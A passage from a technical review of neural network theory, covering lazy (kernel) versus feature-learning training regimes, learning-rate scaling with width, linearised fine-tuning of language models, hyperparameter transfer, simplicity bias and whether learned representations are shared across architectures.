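Both tasks have two classes and small images, and Vyas and colleagues don't claim that the same gaps appear everywhere. They compared each network only with its own kernels, so a different kernel might scale better. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that a practical convolutional network is a slightly noisy version of its NTK.

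### The order in which kernels and networks learn

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, found a resemblance between kernels and networks that do learn features. They studied rotation-invariant kernels, which include the NNGP and NTK of fully connected networks, and predicted how kernel regression error falls with more training data on CIFAR-5m, images of house numbers, and ImageNet. The prediction needs only the covariance of the inputs and a polynomial decomposition of the target, so it doesn't require computing the kernel matrix.

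Let $\gamma_i$ be the variance of the images along their $i$-th principal direction. For a polynomial of degree $k$ that has degree $\alpha_i$ in direction $i$, the approximate eigenvalue is

$$\lambda=c_k\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i},$$

where $c_k$ depends on the kernel. A kernel learns polynomials with large eigenvalues from fewer examples. Suppose that two directions have variances 0.5 and 0.1, and that $c_1=c_2=1$. A quadratic function of the first direction then has eigenvalue 0.25, while a linear function of the second has 0.1, so the kernel learns the quadratic one first. The variances of real images are very unequal, which helps explain why kernels do better on photographs than the lower bounds for spheres might suggest.

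Karkada and colleagues proved this approximation for Gaussian inputs in two limiting cases and found that it often works well for real images. They then trained fully connected networks in the feature-learning regime on CIFAR-5m. These networks learned the polynomials in the order the formula predicts for kernels, even though their features were changing. The order in which a network learns the parts of a task therefore doesn't show whether its training is lazy.

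## Measurements of how far practical training is lazy

Most practitioners use the standard parametrization rather than µP or the NTK parametrization. They draw each weight with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs its unit receives, and train the whole network with one learning rate, which they tune again for each model size. Under plain gradient descent, this should make wide networks lazy. By Yang and Hu's analysis, the learning rate must shrink like $1/n$ to keep the outputs from diverging, and at that rate the change in hidden representations during training vanishes as the width grows. Yet the learning rates that work best in practice shrink much more slowly, often like $1/\sqrt n$, and the networks do learn features. Going from width 256 to 4,096, the $1/n$ rule cuts the learning rate by a factor of 16, while $1/\sqrt n$ cuts it by a factor of 4.

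### Cross-entropy and large learning rates

In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) traced this discrepancy to the loss function. The $1/n$ limit on the learning rate holds for squared error, but most classifiers and language models train on cross-entropy. For cross-entropy, a softmax turns the network's outputs (logits) into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer.

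Two other explanations had seemed plausible. The $1/n$ rule assumes that weight changes align with the activations they multiply, and this alignment might weaken in a finite network during long training. Haas and colleagues measured it in transformers over about 2,000 batches. It weakened somewhat, but by nearly the same amount at every width, so it can't explain a discrepancy that grows with width. The other explanation was the "catapult" effect, in which a learning rate that is slightly too large moves the network into a flatter region of the loss, where training becomes stable again. They analysed this effect in a two-layer linear network with squared error and found that the standard parametrization still needs learning rates of order $1/n$.

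The key factor is how large the loss gradient becomes when a logit is large. For squared error, the gradient with respect to a logit $f$ with target $y$ is $f-y$, which grows with $f$. For cross-entropy it is $p-y$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, so its magnitude never exceeds 1.

Suppose a network has width 10,000 and a single logit, and only its readout weights are trained, with a learning rate of $1/\sqrt n=0.01$. A step on an example changes that example's logit by the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit, times the learning rate, times the squared length of the hidden representation, which is about 10,000. The logit therefore moves by about 100 times the gradient. If it starts at 0 and the target is 1, squared error sends it to 100, then to −9,800, then to 970,300. With cross-entropy, the network starts at $p=0.5$ and the first step raises the logit to 50. The gradient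 is then about $10^{-22}$, so further steps on this example barely change the logit. Steps on other examples may later make it negative, but no single step on this example can move it by more than about 100, because the cross-entropy gradient is never larger than 1 in size.

The hidden layers remain stable for a related reason. In Yang and Hu's calculation, a hidden coordinate moves by the learning rate times $n$ times the size of a readout weight. Readout weights start at about $1/\sqrt n$, and with bounded gradients a learning rate of $1/\sqrt n$ changes them by about that much per step, so each hidden coordinate moves by order 1. A larger learning rate would make the readout weights grow, and the hidden layers would blow up too.

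With all constants set to 1, the orders of magnitude for cross-entropy at width 10,000 are:

| Learning rate | Logits | Move of a hidden coordinate | Training with cross-entropy | Training with squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n^{-1}$ | 1 | 0.01 | stable and lazy | stable and lazy |
| $n^{-3/4}$ | 10 | 0.1 | stable, becomes lazy slowly | diverges |
| $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 | 1 | stable, learns features | diverges |
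| $n^{-1/4}$ | blow up | blows up | diverges | diverges |

Haas and colleagues call the range in the two middle rows "controlled divergence". In this range, the logits grow without bound as the network widens, but the activations and gradients don't. Yang and Hu's dichotomy theorem does not cover this range, because their definition of stability requires bounded outputs. A wide standard network can therefore learn features without contradicting the theorem.

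The limit at $1/\sqrt n$ also differs from µP. Its first hidden layer still does not change in the limit, since its updates are of order $1/n$, and its logits grow with the width. A network with logits of order 100 is nearly certain of every answer, including the wrong ones, and Haas and colleagues suggest that this growth may partly explain why practical networks are overconfident.

### Tests on image classifiers and GPT models

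The proof covers fully connected networks trained by plain gradient descent for a fixed number of steps. It gives the largest learning rate that stays stable as the width grows, which may not be the best one. Haas and colleagues therefore trained fully connected networks with up to 16,384 units per layer and GPT-style language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters (width 4,096).

The best learning rate fell roughly like $1/n$ with squared error on MNIST and roughly like $1/\sqrt n$ with cross-entropy. In both cases it was often close to the largest stable rate. On CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and a rate proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, hidden-layer updates stayed the same size as the network widened, while input-layer updates shrank. The predicted exponents were already accurate at width 512, which suggests they are not peculiar to the infinite limit.

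They also compared cross-entropy and squared error in µP, where every layer learns features under either loss, and found a much smaller gap in training accuracy than in the standard parametrization. This fits their explanation well and suggests that part of cross-entropy's reputation comes from the learning rates it allows, although other differences between the losses may contribute.

GPT models trained by plain gradient descent also followed the $1/\sqrt n$ rule. But practitioners train such models with Adam, which requires different reasoning because it changes every weight by about the learning rate, however small the gradient. A hidden unit sums $n$ such changes, aligned with its inputs, so a learning rate of order $1/n$ already moves it by order 1, which puts training in the feature-learning regime rather than the lazy one.

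The best learning rate for GPT models trained with Adam also fell roughly like $1/\sqrt n$, apparently because of layer normalisation, which includes a trainable scale for each coordinate. Each scale affects only its own coordinate, with no sum over $n$ terms, so it needs a learning rate that does not shrink with width. A single learning rate for the whole network is therefore a compromise between these scales and the hidden matrices. When Haas and colleagues removed the trainable scales, the exponent of the best rate moved from about $-1/2$ towards $-1$. The same $1/\sqrt n$ can thus have different causes, so observing it doesn't by itself show which limit a network is near.

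For ordinary training on cross-entropy, these experiments are strong evidence that the NTK limit does not describe what happens in the hidden layers. But they test only how the size of a change depends on width, so a hidden layer whose representation changes by 2% at every width would pass the same test as one whose representation changes completely.

### Agreement between networks of different widths

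If practical networks are close to a feature-learning limit, widening them further should change little. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* by training the same architecture in µP at many widths and comparing the results. They mostly used each example once, as developers of large language models usually do, so that memorisation would not complicate the comparison.

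The width needed for nearly identical loss curves depended heavily on the task:

| Data | Length of training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (artificial images) | one pass, 5 million images | 128 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | four passes with altered copies | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | one pass | about 4,000 |

People do train networks of these widths. GPT-3, for example, has a width of 12,288.

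Equal losses alone would be weak evidence, for the same reason that equal accuracies are, so Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues also tracked the networks' outputs on individual test images and missing words. The logit for the correct answer followed nearly the same path during training in all sufficiently wide networks. Across the test set, the distance between a network's logits and those of the widest network shrank steadily as width increased.

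The internal measurements bear most directly on laziness. In the last block of a residual network trained on CIFAR-5m, the values that different units compute before the activation function had a Gaussian distribution at initialisation. After training, the distribution had shifted and was clearly no longer Gaussian, and yet it was almost the same at every large width. In a lazy network it would have kept its original shape, because no unit moves appreciably. The feature kernels converged as the width grew, as did the attention weights of transformers. (The transformers' hidden values stayed closer to Gaussian, but their mean and variance changed.)

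This agreement is statistical. In the limit, the units of a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution, so two networks can have the same feature kernel even though no unit in one corresponds to a particular unit in the other. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture, data and training procedure, and used the widest network they trained as the reference, since nobody can train an infinitely wide one. They report that the same consistency does not appear in the NTK parametrization at these widths.

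### Where the agreement ends

On ImageNet and on text, networks of different widths behave similarly early in training and then drift apart, with narrower networks diverging from the wider ones sooner. This is consistent with a limit taken at a fixed number of steps, but it means the infinite-width description may cover only the early part of long training runs, such as those of language models.

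Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues split the deviation into two parts. One is random variation between initialisations, which is inversely proportional to the width and can be removed by averaging the outputs of several networks. The other remains after averaging. A large group of averaged narrow networks still did worse than one wide network, and on the harder tasks this remaining gap was much bigger than the random part. Researchers therefore can't recover the limit by training many narrow networks and averaging them.

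Repeating the data also breaks the agreement. When networks trained for many passes over 200,000 images, their training errors did not converge with width, even in relative terms at the largest sizes, although their test errors did. With half of the labels replaced by random noise, the networks clearly overfit, and wider ones were no longer reliably better. Much of the earlier theory, including the kernel results for a fixed dataset, concerns repeated data. Language models that see most of their text once are closer to the setting where the agreement holds, but language was also the task that needed the greatest width.

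### Hyperparameter transfer

Yang and colleagues showed in 2022 that in µP the best learning rate stays nearly the same as the width grows, so one can tune a narrow model and use the same setting for a very large one, which would be expensive to tune directly. They also noted that wider networks always did better than narrower ones in µP. Researchers often cite the transfer of learning rates as evidence that real networks follow the µP limit, because two networks with the same training dynamics should have the same best learning rate.

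The inference works less well in the other direction, because any limit in which training stops depending on width should give transfer, including a lazy one. In Haas and colleagues' MNIST experiment with squared error, for example, the best learning rate transferred roughly across widths when scaled like $1/n$, even though the standard parametrization is lazy in that limit. Their GPT models trained by plain gradient descent showed approximate transfer with rates scaled like $1/\sqrt n$, although the logits in that limit diverge and the input layer hardly learns. There, transfer seems to come from the stability threshold. If the best learning rate is just below the largest stable one at every width, the two scale with width in the same way, whatever else changes inside the network.

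After extensive transformer experiments, Everett and colleagues recommended combining µP's learning rates for Adam with the standard parametrization's larger output weights, partly because the best learning rate transferred well across widths. Haas and colleagues tried this combination on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and artificial data. The largest stable learning rate stayed constant with width, as expected, but the best learning rate fell as width grew, so a rate tuned on a narrow network was too high for a wide one. They attribute the drop to logits that grow with width, which µP's smaller output weights prevent.

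The exact conditions under which transfer works are poorly understood (Haas et al.). µP's success in practice is reasonable evidence that its scaling keeps training similar across widths, but one still has to look at a particular network's representations to find out whether it has learned features.

### Fine-tuning with a fixed kernel

The evidence for near-lazy training in large models comes mostly from fine-tuning, which starts from pretrained weights instead of random ones. One can linearise a network around any setting of its weights, so a pretrained model has a well-defined tangent kernel, and fine-tuning is lazy to the extent that this kernel stays constant.

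Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied this with RoBERTa-base, a language model of about 125 million parameters that predicts missing words. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks with only 16 or 64 examples per class. To classify a film review, for instance, they added a prompt such as "It was" followed by a gap, and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". They then fitted the kernel of the pretrained model to the same examples. The results with 64 examples per class and plain gradient descent include:

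| Task | Fine-tuning | Fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Sentiment (MR) | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |

The kernel consistently reached at least 90% of the accuracy of fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. A kernel can match a network's accuracy without describing how the network trains, so Malladi and colleagues tested two further conditions. The linearised network had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel's entries had to be less than 2.0. Eight tasks met all the conditions.

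These thresholds are generous. A task would still count as kernel-like even if the linearised model missed nearly half of the gain and the kernel's entries doubled. Malladi and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and ask readers to look at the underlying measurements. I read the eight tasks as cases where linearisation is a useful approximation, which is much weaker than the exact statement in the infinite-width theorem.

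The prompt was crucial. On tasks where the kernel was within 3 points of fine-tuning with a prompt, it fell up to 16 points behind when they used a new output layer instead. They give a theoretical reason, using tensor programs that start from pretrained weights. If a good prompt turns the task into something that pretraining already covered, so that a wide enough pretrained model has almost no error on it before fine-tuning, the weights need to move only a little and training stays close to linear. Similarly, Chizat and colleagues' criterion for laziness is proportional to the initial error.

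This explanation fits some of the failures, such as TREC, where the prompt was a single colon and gave the model almost no information about the task. It does not fit the entailment tasks, in which the model judges how two sentences are related. The kernel did well on QNLI and RTE, where the pretrained model started near chance, and poorly on MNLI and SNLI, where the model started far above chance.

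Whether training is lazy also depends on the training procedure. On AG News the kernel always did well, but fine-tuning with Adam did not behave like the kernel. Malladi and colleagues suspect that their search for the best learning rate picked one large enough to move training out of the linear regime. So a task may have a good lazy solution that ordinary fine-tuning does not reach.

### Measurements on larger models

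Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language-model fine-tuning is nearly linear, and besides Malladi and colleagues they refer to Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. The second of these rests on a weaker assumption than a fixed kernel. Ren and Sutherland studied how learning one response changes the probabilities of others. For a single output token, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates their formula for one training step on the example $(x,y)$ as

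$$\Delta\log\pi_t(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,A_t(x')\,K_t(x',x)\,G_t(x,y).$$

Here $G_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at $x$, $K_t$ is the tangent kernel at step $t$, and $A_t$ converts changes in logits at $x'$ into changes in log-probabilities. Like the earlier training equation, the formula allows a different kernel at every step, so describing a whole fine-tuning run requires an assumption about how $K_t$ changes. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) says that Ren and Sutherland checked the assumption that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable. This assumption would still hold if every entry of the kernel tripled.

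Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, measured how the tangent kernel changed while they fine-tuned two models with about 8 billion parameters, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small low-rank correction to each. The kernel's size changed, but its direction hardly did. The cosine similarity between the current and initial kernel matrices, each treated as a long vector, stayed above 0.99.

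A cosine of 0.99 still allows substantial change. Their theorem permits a deviation from fixed-kernel training of up to a fraction $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}/(1-\varepsilon)$ of the size of the initial kernel, which is 14% for $\varepsilon=0.01$. A few large eigenvalues can also dominate the cosine. For example, if a kernel matrix has one eigenvalue of 100 and fifty eigenvalues of 1, tripling all fifty would still give a cosine of 0.99, although the network would then learn three times faster along every direction but one.

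Real kernels can be at least this uneven. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) computed kernels for RoBERTa-base with LoRA, each on 32 examples. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest was often in the thousands, even after they added a small constant to both. A comparison weighted towards the small eigenvalues would be a much harder test of whether the kernel stays fixed.

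Wang and colleagues also used the initial kernel to select training data. They started with 1,000 examples from a specialised field such as medicine or law, then added the 9,000 general examples most similar to these under the kernel. For Llama3-8B-Instruct this raised the average score by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 for the specialised examples alone. Adding random general examples also helped, so not all of the gain is due to the kernel. But random examples helped less, which suggests that the kernel at the start of fine-tuning contains information about which examples will help later.

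Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the linear description more directly, and their results are less favourable than their title. They added a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ that holds the weights near their pretrained values $\theta_0$, and proved a bound on how far the fine-tuned model can then stray from its linearisation. On the sentiment task SST-2 they measured:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Distance the weights moved | Gap between outputs and linearised outputs | Accuracy |
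|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 2.96 | 92.4% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

The penalty always kept the weights closer to their starting values. But the gap between the fine-tuned model and the linearised model was larger at $\lambda=0.1$ than with no penalty, and it fell clearly below its unpenalised value only when $\lambda$ reached 10. The two models were closest at $\lambda=50, but accuracy had dropped by then. The penalty can therefore push fine-tuning towards the lazy regime with a modest loss of accuracy, but ordinary fine-tuning in this experiment was not especially close to that regime.

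### What a pretrained kernel contains

A fixed kernel during fine-tuning does not mean that the model never learned features. Write the output as $f(x)=v\cdot z(x)+b$, where $z(x)$ is the last hidden representation. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) splits the tangent kernel of such a model into a part from the output layer and a part from everything below it. For a single output,

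$$\Theta(x,x')=z(x)\cdot z(x')+1+\sum_{\theta}\Bigl(v\cdot\frac{\partial z(x)}{\partial\theta}\Bigr)\Bigl(v\cdot\frac{\partial z(x')}{\partial\theta}\Bigr),$$

where the sum runs over all the weights below the output layer. The first term is the feature kernel, without its division by the width. In a random network it reflects the architecture and the raw inputs. In a pretrained network it reflects whatever pretraining taught the hidden layers, and so do the derivatives in the last term. If pretraining has brought the representations of "delightful" and "charming" close together, a correction on a review with one of these words carries over to reviews with the other, even if no representation moves during fine-tuning.

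The linear example from earlier illustrates both stages. With the output multiplier $c=1$, training on $x_1$ with target 1 raised the feature kernel of $x_1$ from 1 to 1.41. If we treat this as pretraining and then fine-tune on $x_1$ with target 1.1, the same formula, $\sqrt{1+f(x_1)^2}$, gives 1.49. Fine-tuning changes the feature kernel by 5%, compared with 41% in pretraining. The two stages have the same width, parametrization and learning rate, and differ only in the size of the initial error.

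The tangent kernel between the stages also depends on the first task. Scaled by the learning rate, it starts at 2 for both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and after pretraining it is 2.83 for $x_1$ and 2.41 for $x_2$. Lazy training from this point would therefore correct errors at $x_1$ faster than at $x_2$.

*How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) reports that a pretrained network's tangent kernel changed more slowly during fine-tuning than that of a randomly initialised network trained on the same data. Wei and colleagues found that kernels from pretrained image models came within 6 points of fine-tuning's accuracy on several recognition tasks. In the lazy limit, pretraining would leave the kernel unchanged from random initialisation. So if a pretrained kernel does much better than a random one on the same examples, that is evidence that pretraining was not lazy.

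Comparing kernels only before and after fine-tuning can also miss feature changes that happen in between. Suppose the second task in the linear example has target −1 at $x_1$. The output then has to pass through 0, and the feature kernel of $x_1$ falls by almost a third, from 1.41 to 1, before returning to 1.41.

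## What carries over between trained networks of different architectures

Interpretability researchers usually study one trained network at a time, so they need a reason to expect their findings to hold for others. The infinite-width theorems give little reason to expect this of findings about learned features. They show that every standard architecture has the same kind of limit and that large networks are close to it, but it doesn't follow that a finding about the features of a large convolutional network will hold for a large transformer.

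### From a shared limit to shared features

The phrase "the same kind of limit" is ambiguous because a wide network can approach either the fixed-kernel limit or a feature-learning limit, depending on how its weights scale with width. Both limits exist for nearly every architecture, the main exception being attention with its usual scaling. Large networks are plausibly close only to the feature-learning limit, since the networks that behaved alike across widths used µP and changed their hidden representations. The argument therefore has to be about the feature-learning limit throughout.

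Even then, the closeness of practical networks to the limit is a hypothesis, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. It treats practical networks as noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a grid of points approximates a continuous process. They say that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it, and that it would be false if finite size had a general benefit that couldn't be obtained any other way. There is also more than one infinite network to compare with. In a residual network with $L$ layers, multiplying each layer's contribution by $1/L$ gives a limit in which the representation changes smoothly with depth, while multiplying by $1/\sqrt L$ gives one in which it diffuses randomly. Transformers in these two limits reach qualitatively different solutions, and it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

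Suppose that both premises are true anyway. The conclusion still needs a third premise, that two architectures with the same kind of limit learn the same features. Compare the central limit theorem. The total of many dice rolls and the total of many people's incomes both have roughly Gaussian distributions, but nobody would estimate one from the other. The width theorems support three claims about a pair of architectures to very different degrees:

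| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| They have the same kind of limit | proved for almost all standard architectures |
| They have the same limiting kernel | usually false, though true in special cases such as convolution without pooling, with or without shared filters |
| They learn the same features | no features to share in the fixed-kernel limit, and no general result in the feature-learning limit |

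The third claim can fail even when two architectures learn the same function from the same data. Take images with just two pixels, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and train on the image $(1,0)$ with target 1 and the image $(0,1)$ with target 0. One network is the fully connected linear network from the earlier example. The other is convolutional, with a filter one pixel wide, so that hidden unit $i$ multiplies both pixels by the same weight $u_i$ and each position has its own readout weights:

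$$f(p)=\frac cn\sum_{i=1}^n u_i\,(v_i\,p_1+w_i\,p_2).$$

As before, the squares of the weights initially average 1 and the products of different weights average 0. Training on the first image changes $u_i$ and $v_i$ by the same equations as in the fully connected network, so with $c=1$ the average of $u_i^2$ ends at 1.41. But $u_i$ also processes the second pixel, so this training also raises the second image's feature kernel.

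| | Before training, both | Fully connected, trained | Convolutional, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for $(p_1,p_2)$ | 0 | $p_1$ | $p_1$ |
| Feature kernel of the first image | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Feature kernel of the second image | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Similarity of an equal mixture to the first image | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Similarity of an equal mixture to the second image | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

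The fully connected network learns to represent the mixed image as more similar to the first image than to the second. The convolutional network doesn't, because it cannot amplify one pixel without amplifying the other. The values in the table do not depend on the width $n$, so making the networks wider would not make them more similar.

Knowing that two networks are both in the feature-learning regime also helps little, because the regime describes only how much their representations moved. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) separate the strength of feature learning from the quality of the features, which they measure by how much lower the network's test error is than that of its tangent kernel. To test whether stronger feature learning comes with better features, they trained networks on real labels and on randomly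 shuffled ones, which contain nothing that could help on new data.

Göring and colleagues found that the tangent kernel of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 changed by similar amounts with real and shuffled labels. They also counted how many eigenfunctions of the last layer's feature kernel account for 95% of the network's output, and this count did not separate real from shuffled labels either. Performance on new data, however, differed greatly. In one of their fully connected networks, trained on 20,000 examples of an artificial task, the test loss was 0.0000002 with real labels and 6.4 with shuffled ones. If the strength of feature learning cannot distinguish a network that learned the task from one that memorised noise, equal strength in two architectures is weak evidence that they learned the same thing.

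In physics, systems belong to the same universality class when their large-scale behaviour agrees despite different microscopic details. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want to apply the physics behind this idea to interpretability. They describe width as a control parameter that selects a broad regime, but leave open how far a universality class constrains what a model does.

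### The empirical case for universality

Simon and colleagues present useful limits and universal phenomena as separate lines of evidence that a theory of deep learning is possible. They argue for universality from observations of trained networks and do not derive shared features from shared limits.

In image recognition, convolutional networks and transformers perform about equally well when the computing power, data and training recipe match. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into images, agree even more closely, with models built on a U-Net (a convolutional design) and on a transformer producing nearly identical images from the same noise. Researchers have also found similar internal representations across networks with different initialisations, widths, architectures and objectives, and even between language models and vision models, where the similarity grows as the models get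 larger and better.

From this, Simon and colleagues argue that behaviour common to many systems should depend mainly on what those systems share, so it should be simpler to explain than everything about any one of them. The shared factor may be the data. Many kinds of images and sounds have power-law spectra, word frequencies follow a power law in many languages, and both images and text have hierarchical structure. If trained networks mostly reflect such regularities, one theory could cover many architectures.

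They expect such a theory to help interpretability researchers, who often assume that features are directions in activation space, that a mechanism sits in an identifiable part of the network, that only a few features matter for any given input, and that complex computations combine simpler ones. A mathematical theory could show when each assumption holds. It could also explain how mechanisms form during training, whereas most interpretability work describes them only after they have formed.

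This argument is much better than the one from limits because its evidence concerns what networks learned. Its scope depends on how many kinds of networks researchers have compared and what they measured. Two diffusion models that generate nearly identical images compute nearly the same function, but they may not have learned the same features, since the two-pixel networks computed nearly the same function with different ones. Simon and colleagues themselves say that nobody fully knows how similar representations become or in which settings.

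### Do trained networks favour simple functions?

Architectures that learn different features could still share a preference for simple functions. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis proposed that this preference exists before training. Randomly drawn network weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones.

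Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested the idea on functions that turn seven bits into one. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3\times10^{38}$. They drew random weights 100 million times for a network with ten layers of 40 tanh units and counted how often each function appeared. To measure a function's complexity $K(f)$, they listed its 128 outputs and applied a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, the family of methods behind ZIP files. Earlier work by the same group had found that the probability of a function roughly obeys

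$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

for some constants $a$ and $b$. The bias has to be this strong to matter, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly like $2^K$. If $a=1$, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. That is close to what Mingard and colleagues saw when the initial weights had a scale of 1.

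When they raised the scale to 8, the bias weakened. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more likely than the average function, but complex functions outnumber them so heavily that the random networks mostly computed complex ones. They then trained both versions on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the network with large initial weights made many more errors. Both versions have the same architecture, and Yang's theorem gives both a Gaussian process limit. The form of the limit therefore leaves open whether a network's preference for simplicity is strong enough to help. (In ReLU networks the bias barely changed with the scale.)

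All of this concerns random weights. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) connected it to training in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They compared how often stochastic gradient descent arrives at a given function that fits the training data with the chance of getting the same function by drawing weights at random until they fit. Drawing weights this way would take far too long, so they estimated that chance with Gaussian processes. The two probabilities agreed to a first approximation. If they agree in general, the architecture and the initial weights explain most of why networks generalise, and gradient descent contributes little.

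These results set off a dispute on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum in 2021. In the comments on the post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a critic distinguished two claims:

- Likely functions are simple.
- Simple functions are likely.

The bound above supports only the first claim, since it caps the probability of complex functions but sets no minimum for simple ones. The critic pointed out that the bound would hold even if a network could learn only linear functions. An ideal learner that prefers short descriptions satisfies both claims, so it needs only a modest amount of data to find any pattern with a short description. If the second claim doesn't hold for a network, it might need enormous amounts of data to learn some simple patterns.

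In a second discussion, *Parsing Chris Mingard on neural networks*, Mingard agreed that his group claims only the first. He gave the identity function, which copies its input to its output, as an exception to the second. It is very simple but takes up little of the parameter space. He expects such exceptions to be rare.

A commenter there worked through a case small enough to calculate by hand. A network without hidden layers receives two bits, and its two weights and its bias come uniformly from a cube. The shares of the cube are:

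| Function | Share of parameter space |
|---|---|
| Always 1 | 13/48 |
| 1 if at least one input is 1 (OR) | 2/48 |
| 1 if both inputs are 1 (AND) | 1/48 |
| 1 if exactly one input is 1 (XOR) | 0 |

"Always 0" has the same share as "always 1" by symmetry, so the two constant functions fill more than half of the cube, which fits the first claim. XOR is hardly more complicated to describe than AND, yet no choice of weights produces it, which contradicts the second claim. OR also gets twice the share of AND, even though swapping all the zeros and ones turns one into the other. Adding a hidden layer makes XOR possible, but a function's share still depends on both how well it suits the network and how short its description is.

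The other disagreement was about features. Randomly sampling a very wide network's weights until it fits the data amounts to regression with its NNGP, which learns no features. The critic therefore expected random sampling to stop matching gradient descent on harder tasks. He or she cited a study in which finite networks beat their tangent kernels by 0.5 points on MNIST, 13 on CIFAR-10 and 18 on part of ImageNet. Another commenter replied that nobody had shown trained networks consistently beating the NNGP of the same architecture by a wide margin across many tasks.

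Mingard's own reply in *Parsing Chris Mingard on neural networks* was more radical. In his view, learning features does not lead a network to better functions, and only lets a narrow network express functions that would otherwise need a very wide one. He argued that, under random sampling, sampling all the weights gives the same distribution over functions as freezing random lower layers and sampling only the readout, as long as one discards frozen layers that cannot fit the data. The critic accepted this for random sampling but saw no reason to think it holds for gradient descent.

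For some targets, the lower bounds for rotation-invariant kernels support the critic. These bounds apply to the NNGP of a fully connected network, and therefore to random sampling at infinite width, whereas networks trained by gradient descent can need far fewer examples. Random sampling at infinite width therefore cannot be equivalent to gradient descent on those targets, although random sampling of narrow networks might behave differently.

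A more recent paper by Göring and colleagues, including Mingard and Louis, supports the same conclusion. Published in 2025, it attributes the advantage of networks over kernels to learned features. On "staircase" functions such as $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, where each term builds on an earlier one, networks beat their tangent kernels by orders of magnitude once they had about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, the two had similar learning curves up to about 10,000 examples. So agreement between random sampling and gradient descent on small image tasks is a poor guide to tasks with a staircase structure.

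### Comparing learned representations directly

Two networks can have similar representations without having learned anything. For inputs of equal length, the feature kernel of an infinitely wide, untrained ReLU network increases with the cosine between the inputs, whatever the network's depth. Two such networks, one with two layers and one with twenty, therefore rank each input's neighbours in the same order. A common way to compare representations is to check whether two networks agree on each input's nearest neighbours, and by this measure these two would agree perfectly before training. A similarity score between trained networks is evidence of shared learned features only to the extent that it exceeds the score for the same networks before training.

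The cosine between two kernel matrices, another common measure, has the same problem in the two-pixel networks. Training made these networks less alike, but the cosine fell only from 1 to 0.99, which on its own looks like strong agreement.

Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues in which the apparent convergence of large models towards one representation depended crucially on the measure used to compare them. A third way to compare networks is to stitch them together, by feeding the lower layers of one into the upper layers of another and checking whether the combined network still works. This tests whether one network can use the other's representation, which is closer to what an interpretability researcher wants to know than whether the two representations correlate.

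In 2024, Van Rossem and Saxe developed a theory that leaves out the architecture almost entirely. They treat the maps from input to hidden representation and from hidden representation to output as arbitrary smooth functions, and follow how the distance between the representations of two inputs changes during training. The resulting equations described aspects of training in networks with various activation functions and architectures. Because the theory tracks only this distance, agreement means that different networks separate the same inputs in a similar way over time, though possibly along unrelated directions. The theory also assumes that the network is flexible enough for its architecture to impose few constraints. The two-pixel convolutional network does not meet this assumption, because each unit has only a single shared weight.

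Guth and Ménard compared weights instead of activations, also in 2024. They trained convolutional networks of the VGG type on different collections of natural images, aligned the networks, and compared the covariances of the weights in each layer. Over a range of layers, the main directions of these covariances were nearly the same for all the collections. This is good evidence that features carry over from one collection of images to another, but not that they carry over from a convolutional network to a transformer, because all the networks had the same type of architecture.

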